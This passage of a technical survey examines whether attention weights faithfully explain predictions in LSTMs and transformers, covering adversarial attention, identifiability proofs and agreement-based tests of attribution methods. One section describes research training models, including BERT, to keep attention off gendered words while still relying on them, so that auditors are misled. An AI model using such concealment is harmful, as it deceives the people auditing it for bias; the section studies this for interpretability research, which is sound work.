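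Two methods can disagree without either being wrong. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$, the gradient is 0, but removing the input lowers the output by 1. Both numbers are correct, because the gradient measures the effect of a tiny change and removal measures the effect of a complete one. Rollout instead measures how much attention connects a word to the final vector, regardless of which label that vector leads to.

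A correlation between two methods is informative only if there is a reason to expect them to match. Jain and Wallace had a partial reason, since people read heat maps as if the highlighted words were responsible for the output, and removing a responsible word should usually change the output. The low correlations they found are evidence against reading LSTM heat maps this way, but they do not establish which ranking of the words was right.

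### Learning which heads predict the effect of removal

Recent work on large models starts from a different question. Instead of checking whether one fixed summary of attention matches the effect of removing text, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, learned which heads predict that effect. Their method, AT2, gives each head a coefficient and scores a piece of text $s$ by

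$$\text{score}(s) = \sum_{l,h} \theta_{lh}\, a_{lh}(s)$$

where $a_{lh}(s)$ is the attention that head $h$ in layer $l$ gives to $s$, averaged over the tokens of the answer, and $\theta_{lh}$ is the head's coefficient.

Suppose one head gives sentence A an attention weight of 0.5 and sentence B 0.1, and another gives them 0.1 and 0.6. Averaging the two heads ranks B higher, at 0.35 to A's 0.30. If only the first head's attention predicts the effect of removing text, training might set the heads' coefficients to 2 and 0.1. A then scores 1.01 and B scores 0.26, which reverses the ranking.

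To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid a random half of the context tokens from the model 32 times for each of 2,000 examples. Each time, they recorded how probable the original answer remained. They then adjusted the coefficients so that the total score of the visible tokens correlated with this probability. This takes about 64,000 runs of the model. Afterwards, scoring a new answer takes less than half as long as one run.

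They tested the result on new texts by hiding random parts again and correlating the predicted effects with the actual ones. In Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3.5-mini, AT2 consistently outperformed gradients and a plain average over heads. It was comparable to methods that perform many removals for each new text, even in Phi, where the plain average did poorly. It also worked about as well when trained on examples from a general dataset instead of the task at hand. In one example, Phi wrote that a player had kicked field goals of 27, 21 and 25 yards. The head with the highest coefficient attended to words in the source text that seemed very relevant to this statement, while the plain average gave its highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token.

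This is the best evidence so far that attention weights in large decoders contain reliable information about which text affects the output. It also helps explain the earlier failures, because averaging counts a head that attends to a sink as much as one that retrieves the answer. But AT2 is trained and tested on the effects of removing text, so it assumes that removal measures influence correctly. A large coefficient also doesn't show that the head itself carries the information, since its attention may just coincide with that of heads that do.

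*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies a similar idea to a model that reasons about images. For each region of an image and each stretch of the model's reasoning, it records each head's average attention, which gives 1,152 numbers in a model with 32 layers of 36 heads. An estimator learns to predict from these numbers what would happen if the model could not attend to that region. The estimator learns only from examples where the model's final answer was correct, so it may work less well on the model's mistakes, which are often the cases where people most need an explanation.

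## Can different attention weights give the same prediction?

A heat map that highlights "waste" in a film review suggests that the model called the review negative because it attended to "waste". If the model would have given the same answer while attending to other words, that explanation is at best incomplete. A heat map of those other attention weights would fit the prediction equally well.

Different attention weights that give the same prediction aren't always a problem. In "superb, wonderful acting", a classifier could attend to either adjective, and either would fairly explain a positive label. The problem is more serious if the alternative weights fall on words irrelevant to the answer, or if a developer can choose where they fall.

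### Shuffled and adversarial weights

Jain and Wallace looked for alternative attention weights in the recurrent models from their correlation tests. They kept the vector at each word fixed and changed only the weights. In the simpler experiment, they shuffled each text's weights 100 times and took the median change in the output, measured by total variation distance. The change was small for many texts, even when one word had held most of the attention. For instance, the model gave one negative film review a 0.01 probability of being positive, apparently because of the word "waste", but shuffling the weights typically changed the output by only 0.006.

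They also searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the original ones but leave the output almost unchanged. The search looks for $k$ sets of weights $\alpha^{(1)}, \dots, \alpha^{(k)}$ that maximise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{JSD}[\alpha^{(i)}, \hat\alpha] + \frac{1}{k(k-1)} \sum_{i<j} \text{JSD}[\alpha^{(i)}, \alpha^{(j)}] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{TVD}[\hat y(x, \alpha^{(i)}), \hat y(x, \hat\alpha)] \le \varepsilon$$

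where $\hat\alpha$ is the original set and $\hat y$ the output. One sum pushes the new sets away from the original, and the other pushes them away from each other. Jain and Wallace allowed the output to change by $\varepsilon = 0.01$ in classification and 0.05 in question answering, which has more possible answers. JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a distance between two sets of shares:

$$\text{JSD}(\alpha_1, \alpha_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}(\alpha_1 \,\|\, \bar\alpha) + \tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}(\alpha_2 \,\|\, \bar\alpha), \qquad \text{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_t p_t \ln \frac{p_t}{q_t}$$

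Here $\bar\alpha$ is the average of the two sets. The divergence is 0 for identical sets and reaches its maximum of about 0.69 when no word has weight in both.

An invented example shows how such weights can exist. Suppose the vectors at "waste", "time" and "was" would give a classifier scores of −5.0, −4.6 and −4.8. The scores are similar because a recurrent network spreads information from each word to the others. With weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the overall score is −4.94 and the probability of a positive review is 0.007. With weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, the score is −4.80 and the probability is 0.008. The divergence between the two sets of weights is 0.31, and the heat map for the second set highlights "was" instead of "waste".

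Jain and Wallace found adversarial weights for a large share of the texts, often with a divergence close to the maximum. These weights were only slightly harder to find when one word had a high original weight. The main exception was hospital records of patients with diabetes, for which changing the weights did change the prediction. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few words in these records are such reliable signs of the disease that the model's predictions depend on them.

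They concluded that we can't say a model made a prediction because it attended to particular words. They conceded that the model's own attention layer might be unlikely to produce the adversarial weights, and that a prediction can have several good explanations.

### Four tests in reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) turned both concessions into objections in their reply, *Attention is not not Explanation*. A model computes its attention weights with parameters that it learned together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace had instead chosen new weights for each text separately, without using those parameters, so they had not shown that any single model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention provides an explanation, not the only one. A two-way classifier reduces a film review of 179 words to a single number, so it is unsurprising that many sets of 179 weights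 lead to the same number.

They proposed four tests, which they ran on the classification datasets with the same kind of recurrent model. They began by checking whether the models needed attention at all, by training them with equal weights on every word. The scores are F1:

| Dataset | Learned weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital records, diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 |
| Hospital records, anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 |
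| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| Film review sentences (SST) | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| Baseball or hockey posts | 0.942 | 0.934 |
| World or business news | 0.964 | 0.960 |

When a model does as well with equal attention weights as with learned ones, finding other weights that give the same prediction shows little about attention in general. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore dropped the two news and sports datasets and kept the film review sentences as a borderline case. Dropping them weakens part of the case against attention, but it also means conceding that the heat maps for those tasks explain nothing important.

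*Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* (2025) describes a similar result in transformers. The models' query and key weights stayed at random values throughout training, but the models still did well at language modelling and formed specialised circuits. This restriction is milder than making all attention weights equal, because random queries and keys still produce different attention for different texts.

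Wiegreffe and Pinter next measured how much attention weights vary without adversarial manipulation. They trained eight models that differed only in their random starting values. On film review sentences, the weights were surprisingly stable. On records of patients without diabetes, they varied so much between models that the large divergences Jain and Wallace had found there look less impressive. A heat map of such a record may therefore not show how models in general do the task.

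The next test imposes the attention weights from the trained LSTM on a much simpler network, which processes each word without seeing its neighbours. If the weights mark informative words, they should help the simpler network too.

| Weights imposed on the simple network | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
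| Taken from the LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from an adversarial LSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The LSTM's weights helped the simple network more than the weights that network learned itself, so the LSTM's weights are not arbitrary and do identify words useful for the task. This does not show that the LSTM relied on those words, because its vectors also contain information from the surrounding text.

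The adversarial LSTM in the last row comes from the fourth test, which answers the objection that no single model had produced the alternative weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a whole new model to imitate the predictions of the original while moving its attention away:

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\, \text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

Here $a$ is the adversarial model and $b$ is the original. A larger $\lambda$ puts more emphasis on making their attention weights differ. The table gives F1 scores, with the average divergence from the original attention weights in brackets.

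| Dataset | Original model | Best adversary with divergence above 0.4 | Adversary with λ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.775 (0.409) | 0.690 (0.646) |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.942 (0.481) | 0.938 (0.576) |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.823 (0.514) | 0.815 (0.623) |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.906 (0.405) | 0.905 (0.615) |

Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that whole models can have very different attention and nearly the same accuracy, and say this should worry anyone looking for the one true explanation in attention weights. But they point out that Jain and Wallace's method greatly exaggerated how easily the weights can be changed without affecting the predictions. For a review that praised "brilliant and moving performances", Jain and Wallace's method put all the attention on one arbitrary word, while the trained adversary still spread it over several.

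They also point to the simple network's poor scores with the adversary's weights. On both film datasets it did worse with these than with equal weights, which suggests that they lack something that ordinary training provides. On diabetes, the adversary with λ = 0.001 was already a worse classifier itself. But on IMDB, the adversarial LSTM classified reviews as well as the original did, although its weights were a poor guide to the useful words. A reader who sees only a heat map and an accuracy figure therefore can't tell which kind of model produced them.

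### Training a model to hide what it uses

An auditor might check for gender bias by looking at how much attention a hiring model gives to words such as "she" and "Mr". In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) showed how a developer could defeat this check. They also criticised Jain and Wallace's method because nobody would rely on weights that the model does not produce. In Pruthi and Gupta's study, the models themselves produced the misleading weights.

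They chose a set $I$ of forbidden words for each task and added a penalty to the training loss:

$$R = -\lambda \log\Big(1 - \sum_{i \in I} \alpha_i\Big)$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the penalty is 0.69 if the forbidden words get half the attention and 0.01 if they get 1% of it. In BERT, Pruthi and colleagues applied the penalty either to the average over heads or to the head with the most attention on the forbidden words. They also blocked attention between forbidden and permitted words in every layer, so that permitted words could not pass on information from the forbidden ones.

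In one task, the model had to identify the gender of a biography's subject, and the forbidden words were the gendered ones. In another, it had to judge a film review followed by an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia, and the whole review was forbidden. The results are for $\lambda = 0.1$. For BERT, the attention figures are for the head with the most attention on the forbidden words.

| Task | Model | Accuracy without the words (%) | Normal accuracy (%) | Normal attention to the words (%) | Accuracy with penalty (%) | Attention with penalty (%) |
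|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Separate words | 66.8 | 100 | 99.2 | 99.4 | 3.4 |
| Gender | LSTM | 63.3 | 100 | 96.8 | 100 | < 0.001 |
| Gender | BERT | 72.8 | 100 | 99.7 | 99.9 | < 0.001 |
| Film review | Separate words | 48.9 | 70.7 | 48.4 | 67.9 | 36.4 |
| Film review | LSTM | 49.1 | 76.9 | 77.7 | 60.6 | 0.04 |
| Film review | BERT | 50.4 | 90.8 | 96.2 | 90.7 | < 0.01 |

No model could have reached its accuracy on the gender task without the forbidden words, so all three still used them. On film reviews, the two simpler models lost accuracy, while BERT lost almost none. The simpler models may have been too small to do the task while keeping the attention weights on the forbidden words low.

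Pruthi and colleagues then showed people the predictions of such a model with the attended words highlighted. They trained LSTMs to tell surgeons from other physicians by their biographies, using data in which they had deliberately made gender a strong clue. Three graduate students saw 50 predictions for each kind of attention and judged whether gender had influenced each one. They also rated, from 1 to 4, how well the highlights showed what drove the predictions.

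| Attention | Predictions judged to depend on gender | Rating of the highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 3.00 |
| Adversarial, by Wiegreffe and Pinter's method | 0% | 1.00 |
| Trained to avoid gendered words | 0% | 2.67 |

All three models were about 96% accurate and relied on gender. Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversary usually put its attention on a single uninformative word, so participants distrusted it. The model trained to keep its attention off gendered words still highlighted "medicine" and other sensible words, and participants found its explanations almost as convincing as faithful ones. There were only three participants, but they agreed with each other almost perfectly.

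The models got around the penalty in different ways. The LSTM passed the information to neighbouring words before the attention step. When Pruthi and colleagues set the attention on gendered words to exactly zero after training, the LSTM still identified over 99% of genders correctly. In the same test, the accuracy of the model that processes words separately fell to about 50%. That model had instead made the vectors of the gendered words much longer, so that a tiny weight was enough. Multiplying each weight by the length of its vector, as Kobayashi and colleagues do, should reveal the effect of these longer vectors, but not the information the LSTM passed to neighbouring words. Pruthi and colleagues did not trace how BERT got around the penalty.

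Translation models also learned to put less attention on the matching source words. For English to German, this attention fell from 20.6% to 7.0%, while the BLEU score fell only from 24.4 to 23.7. On artificial tasks such as reversing a sequence, models that differed only in their random starting values learned to move attention away in different ways. Some shifted it by one or two positions, and others put all of it on the first position.

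These models show that low attention to a word doesn't prove the model ignores it, which matters whenever the developer has a reason to mislead the auditor. They were trained to produce misleading attention weights, so they aren't evidence that ordinary models' weights are misleading in the same way.

### When a head's output doesn't determine its weights

All the alternative attention weights so far came from searching or training, but for transformers there is also a mathematical argument. El Zini and Awad complain that the debate had no shared definition of what makes attention explainable, and they single out *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) for giving a formal criterion. Under this criterion, a head's attention weights are identifiable if they can be uniquely recovered from the head's output.

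For a text of $n$ tokens, write the head's output as $AT$. Each row of $A$ holds one token's attention weights, and each row of $T$ is the vector that a token supplies, which is $f(x)$ in the formula of Kobayashi and colleagues. Adding a change $\tilde a$ to a row of weights $a$ leaves the output the same whenever the change cancels out:

$$(a + \tilde a)\,T = aT \quad \text{if} \quad \tilde a\,T = 0$$

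The changes that satisfy this condition form the left null space of $T$. The number of independent directions in it is $n$ minus the rank of $T$, which is the number of rows that are not combinations of other rows. Every row of $T$ is computed from a value vector with $d_v$ entries, so the rank can't be higher than $d_v$:

$$\dim \text{LN}(T) = n - \text{rank}(T) \ge n - d_v$$

Each head in BERT's base version has $d_v = 64$. For a text of 128 tokens, $T$ has 128 rows, but at most 64 of them can be linearly independent. At least 128 − 64 = 64 independent changes to the weights therefore leave the output unchanged.

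Attention weights must also add up to 1 and can't be negative. To keep the sum at 1, the changes to the weights must add up to 0. This extra condition leaves at least 63 directions, or at least 447 for a text of 512 tokens. The softmax makes every weight greater than zero, so a small enough step in any of these directions keeps them all positive. Infinitely many valid sets of weights therefore give exactly the same output. The steps may have to be tiny if a head puts nearly all its attention on one token, because the other weights are already close to zero.

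Different attention weights can give the same output. If a head attends to three tokens whose one-entry value vectors are 1, 0 and −1, the weights (0.50, 0.20, 0.30) give an output of 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20. The weights (0.25, 0.70, 0.05) also give 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.20, although the largest weight is now on the second token instead of the first.

This argument does not explain all of Jain and Wallace's results. Their film review sentences had 19 words on average, and the vectors in their LSTM had at least 128 entries, so the weighted sum would normally determine the weights. They still found alternative weights because the classifier reduces that sum to a single probability, which they allowed to change slightly. Different weights can therefore give the same prediction even when the head outputs differ.

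### Which alternatives could a head produce?

The derivation doesn't account for how the weights are produced. Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, point out that a head can only produce weights that can be computed from queries and keys. Each query and key has $d_k$ entries, usually 64, so the matrix of scores before the softmax has rank at most $d_k$. An arbitrary alternative set of weights may need a score matrix of higher rank, which the head could not produce.

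To see how often this happens, they took film reviews of 66 to 128 tokens and built 1,000 random alternatives for each. All the alternatives met Brunner and colleagues' conditions, but every one needed a rank above 64, so the head could not have produced any of them. This makes attention weights more identifiable than the null space alone suggests. However, random alternatives nearly always have a high rank, so the experiment shows that producible ones are rare without ruling them out.

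Bhardwaj and colleagues also made two changes to the transformer's design. They shortened the queries and keys, which further limits the alternative attention weights, and used value vectors with 512 entries, which removes the null space for longer texts, in practice up to about 380 tokens. Neither change reduced accuracy on ten classification datasets. On IMDB, a model with a single entry per key reached 88.4%, compared with 80.3% for the usual 64. This suggests that these small models, trained from scratch, relied very little on attention, so the result is a poor guide to how the change would affect a large language model's accuracy.

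*Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (2026) proves that heads with different query–key matrices can't reproduce one another's outputs across all inputs, even when the output is a single number. Once heads that share a matrix are combined and heads that cancel out are removed, the remaining set is unique. One output may therefore not be enough to identify the weights, but the way the output varies from text to text can be. The proof covers attention heads whose outputs are added together, not a full transformer with many layers.

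### Effective and efficient attention

If some part of the weights has no influence on the output, a researcher can remove it before drawing a heat map. Brunner and colleagues call the rest effective attention:

$$A^{\perp} = A - \text{Proj}_{\text{LN}(T)}\, A$$

The projection is the part of each row that lies in the null space. All sets of weights that give the same output have the same effective attention.

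They applied this to BERT, using the Wikipedia texts of Clark and colleagues. Effective attention was identical to the raw weights in texts of up to 64 tokens and diverged from them as texts grew longer. It lacked the raw weights' large peak at separators in the middle layers and their peak at full stops and commas in the last layers. This fits the explanation that attention to separators does nothing. However, in a text of 60 tokens the null space is normally empty, so effective attention would still show the full separator peak even if the separator's value vector were close to zero. Measuring the length of each contribution would show that such a separator contributes little, even in short texts.

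Effective weights can also be negative, and they need not add up to 1. Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, object that nobody can then read them as shares. This is an objection to effective attention as an explanation. It does not affect the proof that alternatives exist, which already respected both conditions. As a repair, Naim and Asher propose efficient attention, which removes only those changes that leave both the output and the sum of the weights unchanged:

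$$A_{\text{eff}} = A - \text{Proj}_{\text{LN}([T, 1])}\, A$$

Here $[T, 1]$ is $T$ with an extra column of ones. For the head with three tokens that supply 1, 0 and −1, the two methods give:

| Attention weights | Output | Effective attention | Efficient attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.50, 0.20, 0.30) | 0.20 | (0.10, 0.00, −0.10) | (0.43, 0.33, 0.23) |
| (0.25, 0.70, 0.05) | 0.20 | (0.10, 0.00, −0.10) | (0.43, 0.33, 0.23) |
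| (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | 0.97 | (0.49, 0.00, −0.49) | (0.82, 0.33, −0.15) |

In the first two rows, efficient attention works as intended. It is the same for both sets of weights, adds up to 1 apart from rounding, and has no negative values. The last row has a negative value, which makes it a counterexample to Naim and Asher's proof that efficient weights are never negative. The repair therefore guarantees that the weights add up to 1, but some can still be negative.

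Another difficulty, shown in the middle column of numbers, is that the second token's efficient weight is always 0.33, even though the token supplies 0 and contributes nothing to the output. The method picks the weights with the smallest sum of squares that preserve the output and the total weight, which pulls them towards equality. Brunner and colleagues had already considered this version and set it aside because they did not see how to interpret it. Naim and Asher think the pull towards equality may explain why equal weights do so well on some classification tasks.

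The test of efficient attention used the architecture Wiegreffe and Pinter had used, not a modern transformer. Replacing the original weights with efficient ones hardly changed the predictions, because by construction only rounding errors can change them. Efficient weights are also unique only for a given weighted sum. If two different sums lead to the same probability, as they can in Jain and Wallace's classifiers, they have different efficient weights, and which set explains the prediction remains open.

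### Bracket languages

Nobody knows exactly what a good attention pattern looks like in natural language, so *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used a task with a known solution. A Dyck language consists of correctly nested brackets, so "[()]" is allowed and "([)]" is not. To predict which closing bracket comes next, a program can keep a stack, a list from which it always removes the newest entry. It adds each opening bracket to the stack and removes it when its matching closing bracket arrives. A transformer that worked this way would attend to the last bracket still open, and earlier research had reported attention heads that did.

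Wen and colleagues proved that this pattern is unnecessary. They considered transformers with two layers, in which the first layer gives each bracket a vector that depends only on its type and its depth of nesting. For the second layer to predict perfectly at any length, matching brackets must cancel out:

$$u(\text{open}) + u(\text{close}) = 0$$

where $u$ is a bracket's contribution to the attention output, including its weight. Suppose a pair left a small remainder. Inserting the pair thousands of times would make the remainder swamp everything else, and the network could no longer tell which bracket was still open. Under some further technical conditions, this balance is not only necessary but also sufficient.

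Equal attention to all brackets can satisfy the condition. After "[()", the contributions of "(" and ")" cancel, leaving only that of "[", so the next closing bracket must be "]". If several brackets are still open, their vectors encode their nesting depth, and the feedforward network can select the deepest. A heat map of this head would be uniformly grey, although the model solves the task perfectly.

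Ordinary training could still favour the stack pattern, so Wen and colleagues trained small transformers with two layers and one head per layer. The training sequences had fewer than 28 brackets, with two bracket types and up to four levels of nesting. All the models predicted the final closing bracket with at least 97% accuracy, but most of their second-layer attention patterns did not resemble a stack.

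The patterns also varied greatly between models. Wen and colleagues trained 40 models from different random starting values and measured the squared difference between their attention grids on one test sequence. The difference averaged 2.20 for models with information about position and 2.27 for models without it, compared with 2.85 for grids of random weights. It dropped to 0.24 when they fixed the first layer to one particular form, so the variation depends heavily on how much freedom the rest of the network has.

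The models were accurate on short sequences but did much worse on sequences of 400 to 500 brackets, especially when the contributions of matching brackets were poorly balanced. Their high accuracy on short sequences therefore did not mean that they had learned the right algorithm. Adding a training term that rewarded balance improved performance on long sequences. The balance between contributions was thus a better guide to how well a model would generalise than the appearance of its attention.

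Wen and colleagues also proved that two transformers can have the same values in one weight matrix and still perform entirely different functions. Given a large enough transformer with random weights, it is almost always possible to produce such a pair for any one of its matrices by setting some of the network's weights to zero. The proof does not show that training usually produces such pairs.

### Reading a single head

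A head without a recognisable pattern may still be doing what the task requires, because later parts of the network can use evenly spread attention. A clear pattern in one trained model may also be absent from another model with the same accuracy. And a pattern that matches a textbook algorithm doesn't show that the network runs that algorithm. Kadem and Zheng conclude that researchers should intervene on heads to find out which patterns matter.

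The results don't invalidate such interventions. A trained network computes one set of weights for a given text, and researchers can still change a head's output and record the effect, as Kumon and Yanaka did when studying grammar. Wen and colleagues say explicitly that their findings don't contradict work that traces a whole circuit through a model, and they don't rule out that interpretable patterns sometimes emerge.

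*Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) uses an artificial task that several attention patterns can solve, including some that spread over many positions. Training consistently found the pattern in which each head attends to its own small set of positions, so the bracket results may not hold for every task.

Large language models may also be more alike in their overall attention than in their individual heads. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) compared the marginal attention of 26 pairs of models from the Pythia, Qwen2.5 and SmolLM2 families on 100 documents. Marginal attention gives each token a single figure instead of a separate weight in every head. Models with more similar next-token predictions had more similar marginal attention. The paper also proves, under certain assumptions, that if two models' predictions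 respond alike to small changes in the input, each token's influence on the output must also be alike in both. The link between this influence and attention is an experimental finding, not part of the proof.

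## Can an explanation method be tested where the right answer is known?

When a heat map for a film review highlights unexpected words, the map may be wrong, or the model may have relied on those words. Some researchers avoid this ambiguity by choosing tasks in which they can name the decisive word in advance. For example, a model that correctly predicts "are" after "The keys to the cabinet" has probably used "keys", so a correct attribution should score "keys" above "cabinet".

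### Agreement and hybrid documents

In *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) trained small recurrent networks to read the start of a Wikipedia sentence and predict whether the next verb is singular or plural. When the prediction was correct, an attribution method scored a hit if it gave the subject the highest score of all the words. When the prediction was wrong, the method scored a hit if its top word was any noun with the predicted number, such as the singular "cabinet" when the network predicted "is".

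They built a second test for tasks in which a short phrase is enough to decide the label. They shuffled the sentences of a test set, joined them ten at a time and had a network classify each mixture. If the network labels a mixture "electronics", the word that the explanation method scores highest should come from an electronics post. The test needs no human annotation, which can miss real cues. For example, the surname Kolstad appeared 13 times in one collection of newsgroup posts, 11 of them in the electronics group. LRP highlighted the name, but the human annotator had not marked it.

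These are the hit rates for an LSTM:

| Method | Mixed restaurant and shop reviews (%) | Mixed newsgroup posts (%) | Subject of the verb (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 67 | 25 | 63 |
| Gradient × input | 81 | 59 | 73 |
| Integrated gradients | 85 | 60 | 78 |
| Leave-one-out | 85 | 54 | 79 |
| LRP | 91 | 79 | 86 |
| DeepLIFT | 94 | 78 | 85 |
| LIMSSE | 93 | 83 | 67 |
| Random word | 70 | 22 | 27 |
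| Last word before the verb | | | 66 |

LIMSSE, a version of LIME that Poerner and colleagues designed for text, fits a simple model to the network's outputs on snippets of one to six words. It did very well on the mixtures, but on agreement it barely beat the rule of always picking the last word. A snippet can't contain a subject and a verb that are far apart, and in one example LIMSSE highlighted every singular noun. LRP and DeepLIFT were the most consistent across tasks and networks. The length of the gradient did worst, probably because it has no sign, so it mixes evidence for a label with evidence against it.

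Poerner and colleagues acknowledge that their answer key has faults. A positive review usually contains neutral sentences and may contain negative ones. In "few if any events in history are", the word "few" is a good clue that the verb is plural, although it isn't a noun. They advise treating the absolute scores with caution but think the comparisons between methods still hold. That is reasonable as long as the faulty cases lower every method's score by about the same amount.

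### Number and gender in language models

None of those networks was a transformer. Ding and Koehn (2021), in *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*, included a 16-layer transformer. They divided the nouns before a verb into cues, which have the same grammatical number as the correct verb, and attractors, which don't. An attribution passes if the highest-scoring noun is a cue when the model chose the right number, or an attractor when it chose the wrong one. They applied the same rule to gender to test coreference. After "The bride examined the son for injuries because", a model that expects a feminine pronoun should have relied more on "bride" than on "son".

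However, a language model's next-word prediction depends on more than grammatical number or gender. After "At the polling station people", the word "vote" is likely partly because of "polling station", which has no bearing on whether the verb is plural. Ding and Koehn therefore replaced the model's last layer with a probe that predicts only singular or plural, or only the gender. The attribution then explains that narrower prediction, but for a slightly altered model.

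The table gives the percentage of cases that passed, where guessing would reach about 50%. All three methods multiply gradients by word vectors.

| Model and method | Number, news text | Number, templates | Gender, documents | Gender, templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, gradient × input | 45.2 | 30.4 | 28.8 | 40.3 |
| LSTM, SmoothGrad | 78.0 | 95.0 | 79.9 | 98.4 |
| LSTM, integrated gradients | 81.6 | 88.8 | 58.5 | 88.1 |
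| Transformer, gradient × input | 55.1 | 72.3 | 67.4 | 78.1 |
| Transformer, SmoothGrad | 84.2 | 89.5 | 95.6 | 99.4 |
| Transformer, integrated gradients | 73.4 | 84.9 | 82.9 | 80.6 |

SmoothGrad worked best for the transformer on all four datasets. The transformer's lead over the LSTM was largest on documents, where the relevant noun can be hundreds of words earlier. Ding and Koehn suspect that gradients shrink as they pass through a recurrent network, while attention gives them a shorter path.

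A method can pass this test without finding the subject. In "The fact that this happened two years ago and there was a recovery", the subject of the next verb is "fact". A smaller transformer correctly predicted a singular verb, and all three methods pointed to "recovery" as the main cue. This counts as a pass because "recovery" is also singular, but it would have been a miss under Poerner and colleagues' rule. All three methods may have been wrong, or the model may have based its prediction on "recovery" rather than on the grammar, in which case the attributions were right.

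Ding and Koehn also checked whether attributions stay stable when the model's reasoning presumably stays the same. They swapped nouns ("nun" for "woman") and trained a 4-layer transformer to imitate the 16-layer one. The two transformers' SmoothGrad scores had correlations of 0.57 to 0.69, compared with 0.22 to 0.45 for integrated gradients. Passing the agreement test did not guarantee stability. In a quasi-recurrent network, SmoothGrad passed 79% of the gender templates, but its scores had correlations of only about 0.2 when nouns were swapped.

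Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, object to this kind of stability test because a small change in the input can change a model's reasoning without changing its answer. They built a classifier that selects some of the words in a text and assigns a label using only those words. They then replaced about 10% of the words in film review sentences with close synonyms. For 31.8% of the sentences, they found a version that got the same label from an entirely different selection of words. An attribution method that gave both versions the same scores would have been wrong.

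### Agreement in GPT-2 and Llama 3

Later tests avoid retraining the last layer by explaining a difference between two output scores, such as

$$\text{logit}(\text{are}) - \text{logit}(\text{is})$$

where a logit is a word's score before the softmax. A word that makes both verb forms more likely largely cancels out. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022) found that such contrastive attributions match known grammatical evidence better than ordinary ones.

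Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, used them on 29,000 natural sentences and scored only the sentences where the model's prediction was correct. The table gives the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the subject always ranks first and 1/3 if it always ranks third.

| Method | BERT base | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
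|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| LRP | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| AttnLRP | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Length of the gradient | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Gradient × input | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Random | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

ALTI-Logit splits the output score into contributions from each layer and traces the attention heads' contributions back to the input tokens. AttnLRP also passes relevance through the attention weights. ALTI-Logit performed best on GPT-2, but AttnLRP was clearly best on Llama 3. Arras and colleagues cannot explain the reversal, since the two models have mostly similar components.

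The labels used as correct answers can change the results more than the choice of method. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023), which introduced ALTI-Logit, had also used a subject–verb test, but it labelled the first subject in the sentence as the correct answer. In a sentence with several clauses, that subject may belong to another verb. ALTI-Logit scored about 0.60 on GPT-2 small with those labels and 0.81 with the corrected ones.

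### When the model takes another route

All the agreement tests assume that a model with the right answer found it the way a grammarian would. Ju and colleagues show that this assumption can fail badly. They trained a BERT model on multiple-choice reading questions, and it chose the right answer 65.7% of the time. When they deleted the question, leaving only the passage and options, the model kept its original answer in 64.0% of cases. An attribution that gave the question little weight might therefore describe this model well, but it would be wrong by a test based on how people answer questions.

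Subject-verb agreement is a safer test of explanations than reading comprehension because few words other than the subject reveal whether the verb should be singular or plural. Still, the evidence that a model used a subject such as "keys" is indirect, unlike evidence from causal tests such as those in CausalGym.

### Planted shortcuts

Another way to know what a model uses is to put it there. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, added invented tokens to film reviews and to comments labelled as toxic or harmless. They tried three kinds of shortcut:

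- a single token that determines the label
- a token that determines the label only if a second token is also present
- two tokens whose order determines the label

They copied real texts, inserted the tokens at random positions, and labelled each copy according to the shortcut, regardless of its content. Adding these copies made each training set 20% larger.

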